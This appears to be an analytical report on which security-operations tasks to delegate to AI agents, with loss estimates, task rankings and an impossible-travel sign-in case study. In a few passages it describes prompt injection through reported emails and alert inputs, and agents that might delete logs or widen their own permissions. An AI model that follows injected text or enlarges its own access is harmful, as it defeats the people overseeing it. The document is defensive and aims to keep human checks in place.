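Some answers should rule out delegation regardless of the others, because a total score can hide a serious risk. If a team rated the answers to six questions from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous) and added up the ratings, a task rated 2 on every question would score 12. A task rated 5 on one question, because nobody would ever notice its errors, and 1 on the other five would score 10 and appear safer.

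Arora and colleagues list several such "anti-criteria". They would reject an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, if nobody can verify the outcomes, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. They developed their framework with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems. The last criterion is too strict for some SOC work, because sending a message is irreversible but usually harmless. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which grades the tasks people bring to an AI assistant, also puts irreversible tasks in its highest tier, alongside those with major financial or legal impact.

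A more workable rule for triage is to withhold authority if any of these is true:

- Nobody can check the agent's answers, even afterwards.
- Outsiders can write part of the input, and the agent can complete a serious effect without another decision.
- The worst completed effect is serious and the team can't undo it.
- The worst completed effect is serious and an error could go unnoticed.

The team should decide what counts as serious harm before it assesses any task, for example by naming a sum of money or a length of outage. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the threshold just above the harm that could come from the task it wants to automate.

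The second veto resembles the "Rule of Two" in Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security*. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that closes the Lisbon alert has all three, because it reads a browser description that the thief may have written, consults the employee's calendar and changes the alert's status. Even adding a note to the alert changes something, so the veto above also depends on how serious the change is.

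NCSC-UK has taken a similar position on the fourth. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* quotes it as calling an agent "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

A veto applies to the authority to act, so the agent may still gather evidence and recommend a decision. Requiring an analyst's approval changes the answer to the third question, because the agent can no longer act alone. This works only if the analyst decides independently. An analyst who approves closures after reading only the agent's summary will repeat most of its mistakes.

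High volume doesn't need a veto of its own, since a team can usually cap how often an agent acts.

### Four tasks compared

Suppose a company receives 3,000 alerts a month and is considering an agent for four tasks: enrichment, messaging users about their own activity, closing alerts, and disabling accounts that appear compromised. The company, its systems and all its figures are invented.

| | Enrichment | Notifying a user | Closing an alert | Disabling an account |
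|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check it? | Yes, against the source | Yes, from the sent message | Only by investigating again | Yes, after an investigation |
| Who can write the input? | Outsiders, in part | Outsiders, in part | Outsiders, in part | Outsiders, who can also provoke alerts |
| Worst completed effect | False fact misleads an analyst | Message reaches the thief | Attack continues uninvestigated | Vital employee or service stops working |
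| When would someone notice? | Often during triage | Usually within a day | Perhaps never | Usually within minutes |
| Can the team undo it? | Yes | No, but it can send a correction | The status, but not the lost time | The block, but not the disruption |
| How often could it repeat? | 3,000 times a month | 300 times a month | 3,000 times a month | 10 times a month, or hundreds in an hour after a fault |
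| Veto? | No | No, with fixed wording and a separate channel | Yes, unless the team can find wrong closures | Yes for vital accounts, unless a person approves |

Enrichment is low-risk enough to delegate only because an analyst makes the next decision. If a script closes alerts whenever the enrichment note contains a travel booking, a false booking can close an alert about a real attack, so the agent needs the same scrutiny as one that closes alerts directly. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread through long chains of delegation because each agent passes on the work without questioning it. Missing facts are also harder to notice than false ones. An analyst might spot the wrong owner's name but has less reason to suspect that the agent failed to look for mailbox forwarding rules.

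Even a notification can do harm if someone other than the account's owner reads it. If a thief controls an employee's mailbox, an email asking whether she is in Lisbon warns the thief, who can reply that she is. Texting the phone number in her personnel records avoids this in most cases.

Mistakes in disabling accounts usually come to light quickly because users complain, so this task may not be the most dangerous of the four, even though it looks that way. The main concerns are accounts that run important services and attackers who deliberately trigger alerts to lock people out. Waiting for approval is also risky. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an American government alert dated 30 November, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to speed up their intrusions. CISA wants organisations to designate people who can carry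 out pre-approved, tested containment actions. OpenAI would allow automation here only for pre-approved, well-bounded actions. Both positions support deciding in advance which accounts can be disabled quickly, rather than arguing about it during an attack.

### The expected loss from each task

The company can also estimate an average monthly loss for each task by multiplying the number of errors by the cost of each. For closure, it assumes that 0.1% of alerts are attacks, that the agent wrongly closes 5% of those, and that each missed attack costs $200,000:

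- Attack alerts = 3,000 × 0.1% = 3 a month
- Missed attacks = 3 × 5% = 0.15 a month
- Expected loss = 0.15 × $200,000 = $30,000 a month

| Task | Times a month | Errors a month | Cost of each error | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enrichment | 3,000 | 60 | $10 | $600 |
| Notifying a user | 300 | 6 | $50 | $300 |
| Closing an alert | 3,000 | 0.15 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Disabling an account | 10 | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

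Closing alerts causes by far the largest loss, even though it produces by far the fewest errors. A team that ranked the tasks by error count would get nearly the reverse of their ranking by loss.

The $30,000 estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It would exceed $242,000 with the miss rate of at least 40.4% that Tsegai and colleagues measured for common agent designs. The cost of a missed attack is even less certain. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019* reports a median breach cost of $110,000 in 2024 from a study of American insurance claims, which would make the expected loss $16,500 a month. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a global average of $4.99 million, which would make it almost $750,000 a month. The two studies use different samples, and the first figure is a median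 while the second is an average. Neither measures the cost of a missed alert, which may be zero if another alert exposes the same attack an hour later.

The company also needs to compare the result with what happens now. If its analysts read only three-quarters of the alerts, chosen without regard to risk, they would leave 0.75 attack alerts a month unread. At $200,000 each, that is an expected loss of $150,000 a month, even if the analysts made no mistakes on the rest. An agent with a true miss rate of 5% would be a large improvement. The argument for letting agents close alerts is therefore strongest where many alerts now go unread, provided the team has good evidence for the miss rate.

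Ordinary review would be unlikely to provide that evidence. If the company re-examined a random tenth of its closures each month, it would find an average of 0.015 missed attacks a month, or about one every five and a half years. At this volume, sampling alone isn't enough to lift the veto, so the team would also have to test the agent on known attacks.

### Why the average hides the worst losses

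The expected loss of $30,000 a month is an average over very uneven months. If the agent's errors are independent, it misses nothing in about 86% of months (0.95³), and the company loses $200,000 or more in the others. The first few months without a miss would look the same whether the miss rate was 5% or 1%.

Missed attacks also vary in cost. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $10.1 million. The average is still $200,000, so the expected loss is still $30,000 a month. But with 1.8 missed attacks a year, the company would wait about 56 years on average for the large one. Until then, losses would average about $15,000 a month, half the expected loss, and the agent would seem safer than it is.

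Insurance data shows that such a spread is realistic. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 66 of 8,936 claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion, or 0.7%, reached $5 million. Among larger companies, 56 of 235 claims, or 24%, did. The study covers claims of all kinds, and few of them may have begun with a wrongly closed alert, but they show that a typical loss is a poor guide to the worst ones.

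A company with $50 million in the bank could survive a $10.1 million loss, but one with $5 million might not, even though the average loss is the same for both. A team should therefore record the worst credible loss next to the expected one, and treat any loss the organisation couldn't survive as serious in the vetoes above, however rare it might be.

### One error repeated many times

The calculation also treats each closure as independent, although an agent's mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose two agents each miss 5% of attack alerts. The first errs at random, while the second catches every alert from 95% of attacks and closes every alert from the rest, perhaps because it has wrongly learned that a certain administrative tool is harmless. If each attack sets off three alerts, the first agent will close all three in about one attack in 8,000, and the second in one in 20. Both agents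 have the same expected loss in the table, but extra alerts don't protect the company from the second agent's error. An attacker who discovered that error could also exploit it every time.

A team of six human analysts is unlikely to share all the same blind spots, but an agent that handles the whole queue repeats its mistake on every matching alert. At 3,000 alerts a month, or about 100 a day, an error that affects one alert in ten will affect 70 in the first week. Clinton likens an agent that goes wrong to a malicious insider, and cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. In that time, the agent would repeat the error on about 670 alerts.

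For tasks with visible effects, a cap on the agent's actions limits the damage. OpenAI recommends enforceable limits and testing for runaway execution, in which repeated actions disrupt services or spread errors. If the company normally disables 10 accounts a month, its system could block the agent from disabling more than two in an hour without approval. A faulty rule that matched 400 accounts would then affect two of them before a person looked. A cap on closing alerts is less useful, because the agent could stay within it and still close the few alerts that matter. For closures, the company would do better to watch for changes in what the agent closes, such as a rule whose alerts it used to escalate and now always dismisses.

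## Which tasks to delegate first and which to hold back

Read-only enrichment should come first, because it changes nothing and an analyst still makes the next decision. Other tasks rank lower the longer a mistake could go unnoticed and the harder it would be to undo.

| Place | Task | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only enrichment | An analyst can check each fact against its source |
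| 2 | Grouping exact duplicates | A script can verify every match, and an analyst can split a group again |
| 3 | Drafting case notes | An analyst reads the draft, but errors in prose are harder to spot |
| 4 | Checking that tickets are complete | Mistakes cost minutes, but the task also saves little time |
| 5 | Internal notifications from fixed templates | Nobody can unsend a message, and too many of them train people to ignore them |
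| 6 | Sorting reported phishing emails | An attacker may have written the input |
| 7 | Proposing closures | An analyst decides, but may start approving without checking |
| 8 | Closing alerts unaided | A wrong closure may never come to light |
| 9 | Reversible containment | Mistakes show quickly but can stop work at once, and attackers can provoke them |
| 10 | Changing detection rules | One mistake can suppress every later alert of that kind |
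| People only | Deleting logs, changing the agent's own permissions | Either could remove the means of catching or limiting every other mistake |

Closure comes before containment here because a team can begin with a single well-tested alert type. A team that has no good way to find wrong closures might reasonably start with containing ordinary laptops instead, because users complain when their laptops are contained by mistake.

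The usual advice is less specific. In SC Media's *How AI agents can end security's cycle of toil*, Pritesh Parekh, security chief of the software company PagerDuty, recommends starting with predictable, low-risk processes that already have playbooks, and letting agents observe and suggest before they act. His examples include "triage", which covers both the safest task in the table and one of the riskiest. A predictable process with a good playbook may need only a script, as with grouping exact duplicates, finding empty ticket fields and filling in message templates. For many teams, the first tasks that need a model will therefore be enrichment and case notes.

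### How the five early tasks fail

| Task | Input | Output | Check | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Alert and company records | Facts with source and time | Script compares each value with its source | Wrong, old or missing fact | An analyst's own lookup disagrees |
| Grouping | New alerts and open cases | Duplicates attached to one case | Script confirms that the chosen fields match | Second attack joins an old case | One group contains two users, files or destinations |
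| Case notes | Evidence in the case | Draft summary with links | Analyst follows a sample of the links | Unsupported or outdated statement | Analysts rewrite drafts or stop reading them |
| Completeness | Ticket and list of required items | List of gaps | Colleague rereads a sample of passed tickets | Filler text passes as an answer | The next team sends tickets back |
| Notifications | Event, template and staff directory | One message | Delivery log and acknowledgement | Too many messages, or the wrong recipient | Replies slow down and people mute the channel |

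A wrong fact in an enrichment note can lead an analyst to close the alert for a real attack. Suppose an agent investigates an unfamiliar program on a laptop by looking up its hash, a string of letters and digits calculated from the file's contents, in a database of known malware. If the agent miscopies one character, the search will find no match, and the analyst may take that as a sign that the program is harmless.

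Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino report in *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* that language models hallucinate on hashes, random subdomains and generated file names, because such strings have no pattern to learn. Databricks, a data-software company, has its agents retrieve these values with tools instead of relying on the model's memory. A script that passes the hash from the alert straight to the database is safer still, because the model never retypes it.

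An empty field is ambiguous too, because the search may have found nothing or may have failed. Elastic instructs its investigation agent to say so when it finds no related alerts within five minutes of the event. The agent should use different wording when a query fails.

Grouping needs a strict definition of "duplicate". Suppose a rule raises an alert at 9 a.m. because an administrator started a remote-control tool on a server, and an analyst confirms that the work was planned. At 2 p.m. an attacker starts the same tool on the same server from another account. Software that groups alerts by rule and computer would add the second alert to the first case, where nobody may look at it. Requiring the user to match as well would separate the two alerts, unless the attacker was using the administrator's account. The software should therefore also group alerts only within a short time limit and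 open a new case for any alert that arrives after an analyst has reached a verdict.

A group of alerts should include how many there were and when each occurred, because repetition can be evidence. Databricks's agents read six months of a user's alert history, and Shapton and colleagues say the agents escalated several alerts mainly because each was the user's third or fourth suspicious event.

Case notes can sound too certain. Elastic tells the agent that writes its summaries to produce one or two sentences, with "No jargon, no hedging", for an analyst who has five seconds to read them. The note gives a confidence percentage above the summary, but a hurried reader may remember only the unhedged statement. Notes can also go out of date. Elastic's agents update the summary as new alerts join a case but stop once an analyst takes over the case. This prevents the text from changing while the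 analyst is using it, but the summary won't cover later alerts. Showing the time of the last alert it covers would make that gap visible.

Misleading output is common enough to plan for. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Of these, 65% said AI security tools had misled their teams at least once in the previous year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Another 32% said it had never happened. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool a bigger risk than the tool itself.

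A model can catch gaps in tickets that a script would miss. For example, a script would pass a ticket whose "reason for closure" field contains "confirmed with user" because the field isn't empty, but a model can notice that nobody attached the user's reply. Analysts may learn which phrases pass the check, so a team should look for identical wording across many tickets. It should also count how often the check requires something irrelevant, because analysts will do extra work to provide it.

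If notifications use a fixed template and take the recipient from the staff directory, the model can't add a false claim or choose the wrong person. But notifications can be harmful even when every message is correct. If an engineer gets 12 messages each workday and only one a week needs action, she has to read 60 to find it. If she mutes the channel, the delivery log will still show success. The team should therefore measure how quickly people respond to the messages that need action, and combine the others into a daily summary.

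### Sorting phishing reports and proposing closures

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails. User reports, which also cover other kinds of problems, trigger a response at 77% of the SOCs in Crowley's survey. An agent can read each reported email, check the sender, links and attachments, and move likely attacks to the top of the queue. It gives each email a label and a place in the queue, and the analyst who later reads the report checks the agent's work by reaching a verdict.

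Ranking reported emails is riskier than enrichment for two reasons. An email may contain text intended to make the agent label it harmless. And where analysts never finish the queue, putting a report at the bottom has almost the same effect as closing it. If a company receives 40 reports a day and its analysts read 30, the ten that the agent ranks lowest go unread. The analysts could use three of their 30 readings for random reports from the bottom, which would show over time how often the agent ranks a real attack too low to be read.

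Other signs of failure come from outside the queue. A second employee may report the same email, or there may be a suspicious sign-in to the account of someone who clicked the link. Companies that run phishing simulations can also check where the agent ranks the simulated emails, although these may be easier to recognise than real attacks.

When an employee reports an email, the agent shouldn't tell her that it is safe, because she may open the attachment before any analyst has looked at the report. Until a person decides, a fixed message saying that the team has received the report is enough.

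There is little published evidence on this task. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* reports that the company's agents automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in live environments, under expert supervision. It doesn't give an error rate, separate phishing from malware, or explain how much of an investigation the agents must complete for it to count as automated. The figure shows that Microsoft delegates a lot of this work, but not how well the agents do it.

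When an agent proposes a closure, it takes in the case and returns a verdict with reasons. The typical failure is that the analyst stops judging the case independently. An approval rate close to 100% may just mean the agent is right, but it is a bad sign if analysts also approve complex cases within seconds. The team can test for this by hiding the proposal on a random tenth of cases until the analyst has decided. If analysts agree with the agent much more often when they see its proposal first, the proposal is influencing them.

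### What organisations have delegated first

Most organisations that describe their first projects gave agents the entire initial review of a limited set of alerts, and few followed the order above.

Databricks chose to delegate low-severity alerts to AI agents. Its analysts had previously examined these only when they had time. Its first attempt put all the data into one prompt and escalated half of the alerts. The company then built 17 agents, one for each alert source, and added fixed filters that settle between 30% and 95% of alerts, depending on the source, before the agents see them. The agents label the rest "escalate", "monitor" or "close". They have triaged over 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2%.

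Shapton and colleagues report that these escalated alerts were about ten times as likely to be real threats as high- or medium-severity alerts. But the comparison is uneven, because agents had already filtered the escalated alerts and not the others. The result also weakens the case for delegating low-severity alerts first, because it shows that some of them matter a great deal. An engineer estimates a rule's severity before anyone knows what set off a particular alert.

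Databricks doesn't yet know how many threats its agents miss, because analysts label only the alerts that the agents escalate. The company plans to have analysts review some of the other 17,400 or so too. It also says that agents now review every low-severity alert, but its cost controls skip the remaining alerts on days when spending reaches a limit. The 6,500 analyst hours it claims to have saved in 30 days probably include a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

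Anthropic (2026) describes a similar first step in its own security team. Its agent adds context from Slack, internal documents and code, then gives each alert a verdict and a confidence score before an analyst sees it. False positives fell from roughly one in three alerts to 7%, which saves analysts time. But Anthropic says that accuracy is harder to measure than speed and that it is still working out how often the agent misses something an analyst would catch.

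Salesforce also began with first-line triage. According to daily.dev, its agent handles hundreds of alerts a day, agrees with analysts about 95% of the time, and passes uncertain cases to people. Like Elastic's 92%, that agreement rate is a weak measure of missed attacks. At Slack, agents gather the evidence while analysts supervise, and daily.dev reports more than 7,500 investigations in one quarter. A separate "critic" agent reviews the findings before the investigation continues.

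Asplund's *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents* describes a more cautious approach at an unnamed Fortune 500 company. The company's agents use past data to identify duplicates and false positives, and people make the final decision on every closure. The security chief would consider letting agents close both types of alert within a year. Each type deserves a separate decision, because a script can confirm that two alerts match, while calling an alert a false positive takes a judgement that may be wrong.

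Surveys give a broader but less detailed picture. In Bromiley's survey, 56% of respondents use generative AI to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats and 40% to help write incident reports. A person reads the result in most of these tasks, but 39% also use AI for automated incident response. When asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without human involvement, 37% chose alert triage and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Only 25% track the share of real threats that their AI catches, so much of this confidence is based on little measurement.

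The survey records what organisations use now, not what they delegated first. Bromiley also works for the vendor Prophet Security. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, in which 39% used AI for autonomous investigations. Neither survey shows how many of those organisations let an agent close an alert with no person involved.

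### The dispute over containment

Supporters of automatic containment argue that attackers now move too fast for a person to approve each action. Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026, after seeing a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. If approval takes half an hour at night, such an attacker has a long time to act before being contained.

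Some products already act on their own. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Microsoft says its Defender product contains tens of thousands of attacks a month and disrupts attacks such as ransomware in an average of three minutes.

The NCSC's findings don't settle the matter in their favour. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described the agents as noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, which helps fixed detection rules as much as it helps AI. Martin notes that David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has separately warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

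Opponents of automatic containment worry that a system will contain the wrong thing, or too much. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, argues that an attacker could deliberately trigger containment to lock a company out of its own systems. In a laboratory test, simulated attacks led Microsoft Defender to disable every user account, including the administrator's. Microsoft declined to comment on the research for CSO Online's article *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

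Enriquez also saw a real incident in spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't know Defender was responsible, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an attacker moving through the network and called in the security leadership. The containment was justified, but it caused an emergency that an automatic message to the analysts might have prevented.

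Microsoft advises customers to leave the feature on. It told CSO Online that opting out materially increases risk, because even a few extra minutes can make an attack much more damaging. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, thinks automatic containment is most valuable to understaffed teams but warns that attackers can exploit it if nobody configures it carefully. Those teams may also be the least likely to have time to configure it.

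### Containment by fixed policy

A company can get much of the speed without giving an agent authority over accounts. It can decide in advance which few patterns justify containment, what the system will do in each case and which accounts it must leave alone. An agent can start investigating once containment is in place.

Microsoft's description of its product as "deterministic" and "policy-bound" fits the response better than the detection, which uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft runs each new detector in an audit mode first, then releases it gradually. Customers can undo every action, and device isolation expires after a time.

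The published accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Microsoft's documentation gives a confidence level of at least 99%, defined as the precision of the detectors, while its article gives 99.99% without defining it. A precision of 99% would mean 100 mistakes in every 10,000 containments, and 99.99% would mean one. There seem to be no independent measurements of wrong containment. Precision also leaves out some of the harm, since the system can correctly identify an attack and still disable more accounts than necessary.

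How accurate a detector needs to be depends on the account. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *L* the extra damage an attack would do while the team waited for approval, and *C* the cost of containing an innocent account. If the person approving would always decide correctly, automatic containment is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

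Suppose that waiting costs $5,000 on average. The other figures are also invented.

- Ordinary employee's account, where a mistake costs $2,000: 2,000 ÷ 7,000 = 29%
- Account that runs the payment system, where a mistake costs $200,000: 200,000 ÷ 205,000 = 98%

Even a mediocre detector would justify a temporary block on the first account. For the second, 99% precision would barely be enough, and the company would need to know that the figure holds for accounts of that kind. Precision measured mostly on employees' accounts is weak evidence of how the detector performs on an account that software uses all night. No past figure would apply to an attacker who sets off the detector on purpose, so the company still needs a cap on how many accounts the system can disable in an hour.

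Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and network addresses from automatic containment but advises against it, because an attacker who takes over an excluded account won't be contained. Its new isolation feature applies only to workstations, not servers, according to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*. The system can still disable administrators' accounts through a different action. A reasonable compromise is to exclude one emergency administrator account, keep its password offline and alert a person whenever anyone uses the account. If the system locks everyone else out, someone can use that account to reverse the lockout.

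### Rule changes, logs and permissions

An agent can draft changes to detection rules long before it should be allowed to apply them. *New Threats Demand New Approaches*, from the software company Superhuman, describes a detection-engineering agent that writes or tunes rules, validates them and submits them as merge requests, which wait for acceptance. Before accepting a change, an engineer can run the old and new rules on logs from past attacks and see which alerts disappear. This test only catches changes that would hide attacks the company has already seen.

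Deleting logs should stay with people because it can destroy the only evidence that an agent made a mistake, and that evidence can't be recovered without a backup. Delegating deletion also gains little, since most of it is routine removal of logs past a certain age, which a fixed schedule can handle. An unusual request to delete particular entries might come from an intruder.

An agent that can change its own permissions has no dependable limits. If an agent needs another data source to investigate an alert, it can request access and explain why, and an administrator can grant access to that source alone. This may delay the investigation, but the team also learns from the request that the agent's work is expanding beyond what they originally assessed.

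## A routine access check from alert to outcome

Alerts about unusual sign-ins, like the one from Lisbon, suit automation better than most because a script can look up nearly every fact that matters. The remaining facts often have to come from the employee rather than a model. A badly chosen rule or a careless message to the employee can still lead to an alert being closed when the account has been stolen.

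### How rules detect an unusual sign-in

Most of these rules compare a sign-in with the user's own history. Okta's *About behavior types* gives the defaults for its sign-in service, which many companies use. The service compares a device with those used in the user's last 20 successful sign-ins, and a network address with those from the last 50. It also treats an unfamiliar browser as a new device, so an employee who installs Firefox on her old laptop can set off an alert.

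A rule for "impossible travel" calculates how fast the user would have had to move between two sign-ins:

speed = distance ÷ time

Okta's default limit is 805 km/h, a little below the cruising speed of an airliner. Okta's *Add a velocity behavior* gives the example of a sign-in from New York followed an hour later by one from Los Angeles. The cities are about 3,940 km apart, so the user would have had to travel at 3,940 km/h. Leeds and Lisbon are about 1,770 km apart, and the result depends on the gap between the sign-ins:

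- Leeds at 9:00, Lisbon at 10:00: 1,770 km ÷ 1 hour = 1,770 km/h, which raises an alert
- Leeds at 9:00, Lisbon at 12:00: 1,770 km ÷ 3 hours = 590 km/h, which doesn't

A thief in Lisbon can avoid the rule by waiting 2 hours and 12 minutes after the employee's last sign-in. A thief in London, about 270 km from Leeds, needs to wait only 20 minutes.

The rule can also flag the wrong sign-in. Suppose the thief signs in from Lisbon at noon without raising an alert, and the employee signs in again from Leeds at 12:30. The implied travel speed is 3,540 km/h, so the rule flags her sign-in instead of the thief's. If someone asks her only whether she signed in at 12:30, she will truthfully say yes. Any check of an impossible-travel alert therefore has to cover both sign-ins.

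Microsoft's similar detection, "atypical travel", also checks whether the places are unusual for the user. It ignores VPNs and locations that colleagues use regularly. This prevents many false alarms, but it may also help a thief who signs in from a city where the company has an office. The detection first learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes sooner. Okta instead rates every new user's sign-in attempts as high-risk until it has more data. New employees may therefore trigger too few alerts in Microsoft's product and too many in Okta's.

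### Why the location is often wrong

Most false alarms come from the locations, because the arithmetic is simple. A detection rule looks up a place for the network address that the employee's traffic came from, and that may not be where she is. If she signs in from Leeds and five minutes later turns on a VPN that connects through Lisbon, the rule calculates a speed of 21,240 km/h although she hasn't left her desk.

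Mobile networks cause similar errors. A phone abroad often sends its traffic through its home operator before it reaches the internet. At the conference, the employee's phone might appear to be in Britain while her laptop, on the hotel's Wi-Fi, appears to be in Lisbon. The lookup can also be out of date. Okta's *About Behavior Detection* says Okta gets locations from an outside service and updates them weekly, so an address that an operator has just moved to another city may still show the old city.

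Internet providers also often put many customers behind one address, especially on mobile networks, because they ran short of addresses. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, estimate that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. They work at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and found that its customers restrict traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as from others. The median share of automated traffic was almost the same for both, at 4.8% and 4.7%, so many of those restrictions probably affected innocent people.

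A shared IP address can also make a sign-in look safer than it is. A thief who uses the same mobile operator, hotel or commercial VPN as an employee may have the same address.

### Six facts to fetch

No single record settles the matter, so the check should collect several facts that can fail in different ways.

| Fact | Where to find it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
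| Device ownership | Device-management system | The company assigned this laptop to this user | Whether an attacker controls the laptop |
| Sign-in strength | Entry for this sign-in | The user had a passkey, or only a password and a code | Whether someone stole the session afterwards |
| Recent locations | Past month's sign-ins | She has used this place or network before | Whether the location is right |
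| Travel and role | Travel bookings and staff records | She had a reason to be there | Whether it was she who signed in |
| Other alerts | SIEM | The same address or user appears in other suspicious activity | Attacks that no rule detects |
| Later activity | Mail, file and account logs | The account did something a thief would do | What a patient thief will do tomorrow |

The list largely follows Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk, which also recommends a database of known travellers. Sign-in strength deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a fake page can capture a password and a six-digit code and pass them to the real site within seconds. It can't capture a passkey, which is a credential that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website.

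The script should identify the device by its record in the management system, not by the browser description, which a thief can forge. It should also check the account's later activity more than once, because a thief may not have done anything two minutes after signing in. *Reducing false positives with automated SIEM investigations from Elastic and Tines* describes how Elastic handled a related problem with slow data by tagging some rules so that their alerts waited an hour or a day before the checks ran. In a possible theft, waiting gives the thief time, so it is better to decide at once, repeat the activity query after an hour and again after a day, and reopen the alert if something suspicious appears.

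### Close, ask or escalate

The company can now write the decision as a fixed rule with three outcomes. The script first checks whether to escalate the alert, so a reassuring fact can't cause it to miss an alarming one.

| Outcome | Conditions | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Any one of these: the account added a sign-in method, created a forwarding rule or downloaded unusually many files; the same address opened several employees' accounts without explanation; the user has another unresolved alert; the account can administer systems or move money | An analyst receives the six facts and phones the user |
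| Close by fixed rule | No reason to escalate, and all of these: the user's own managed device; a passkey for this sign-in; an approved VPN address, or a travel record that matches the place and date; every lookup worked | The script records the facts, closes the alert and repeats the activity query later |
| Ask the user | Everything else | A message goes out through a separate channel with a ten-minute limit |

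A failed lookup never counts towards closing the alert. If the lookup for later activity fails, the script should escalate, because it can't rule out the most serious signs of theft.

If the employee has a booking for the Lisbon conference and signed in there from her own laptop with her passkey, the script closes the alert. If she has the same booking but the sign-in came from an unknown tablet with a password and a code, the script asks her about the sign-in. If that tablet was also used to set up a forwarding rule, the alert goes to an analyst whatever she answers.

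These conditions are stricter than Microsoft's advice, which is to confirm a sign-in as safe if the user recently travelled to the place in the alert or if the IP address belongs to an approved VPN. A travel record explains the location but not the device. Many employees also announce their conference trips online, so an attacker can rent a server in Lisbon to match the expected location.

An automated check should be able to close an alert only by dismissing the risk, not by confirming the sign-in as safe. In Microsoft's product, dismissing leaves later checks unchanged, but confirming tells the system not to treat similar sign-ins as risky in future. A mistaken confirmation could suppress the next alert about the same thief.

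This needs a model only where a fact appears in free text, such as a calendar entry that says "offsite with the Porto team, back Thurs". An agent can read the entry and pass it to an analyst, but it shouldn't be able to use the entry to meet a missing condition and close the alert, because a thief who controls the account could have written it.

### What Elastic's address query establishes

One of the fixed queries in Elastic's pipeline is a much shorter check. The published query searches the last 24 hours of Okta's logs for the address in the alert and looks for a sign-in evaluation that Okta rated low-risk. If it finds even one, the workflow closes the alert and adds a tag indicating that phishing-resistant sign-in was in use at that address.

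Resolving the alert requires knowing whether this user performed this action. A match shows only that someone recently tried to sign in through Okta from the same address and that Okta treated the attempt as ordinary.

| Condition | In the published query? | What could get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | Yes | |
| Within 24 hours | Yes | |
| Low risk rating | Yes | |
| Same user | No | A thief who shares an address with any employee |
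| Successful sign-in | No | A match with a failed or refused attempt |
| Passkey or similar method | No | A match with a weaker sign-in |
| Separate from the sign-in in the alert | No | A suspicious sign-in that matches the query itself |
| Harmless action | No | Theft of data by an attacker at a familiar address |

The missing condition on success matters because the sign-in events in this part of the log can record failed attempts as well as successful ones, as Okta's *Global session policy evaluation* indicates. Elastic treats a low rating as a sign of phishing-resistant sign-in, which may be true under its own sign-in policy, but the query doesn't check this. The rating reflects other factors, which Okta's *Identity Threat Protection key concepts* lists as a change in the user's behaviour or device since the last sign-in and whether the address is malicious. Okta's *Risk scoring* adds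 past attempts and routing information. According to the same document, the score should complement other security tools, not replace them.

Suppose two employees attend the conference and stay at the same hotel. One signs in with her passkey at breakfast. That afternoon, a thief on the hotel's Wi-Fi uses her colleague's stolen password, and a rule raises an alert. The query finds the breakfast sign-in, and the workflow closes the alert. The problem is larger in an office where 50 people sign in through one address every working day. The query will almost always find a match, so the workflow will close nearly every alert it handles from that office.

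The query works against a common kind of attack, in which someone steals a key to the company's Amazon cloud account and uses it from a rented server. The server will usually have an address that no employee shares. Elastic says that most people who steal such keys connect directly from their own infrastructure. It also acknowledges that the workflow will automatically close the alerts if an attacker works through one of Elastic's computers or its VPN.

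Elastic makes two arguments for accepting this. First, it couldn't run many of these detection rules without its automated checks, which were closing more than 3,000 alerts a day. It estimated that doing this work otherwise would take 94 more full-time employees. Second, an attacker forced to work through a company computer has to get past more than a thousand other rules that monitor those computers. Both are reasonable arguments for checking the address in some form, but neither justifies leaving out the user. The same article describes an earlier, stricter version that required a successful sign-in with a phishing-resistant method in the previous two hours, but that version didn't require the same user either.

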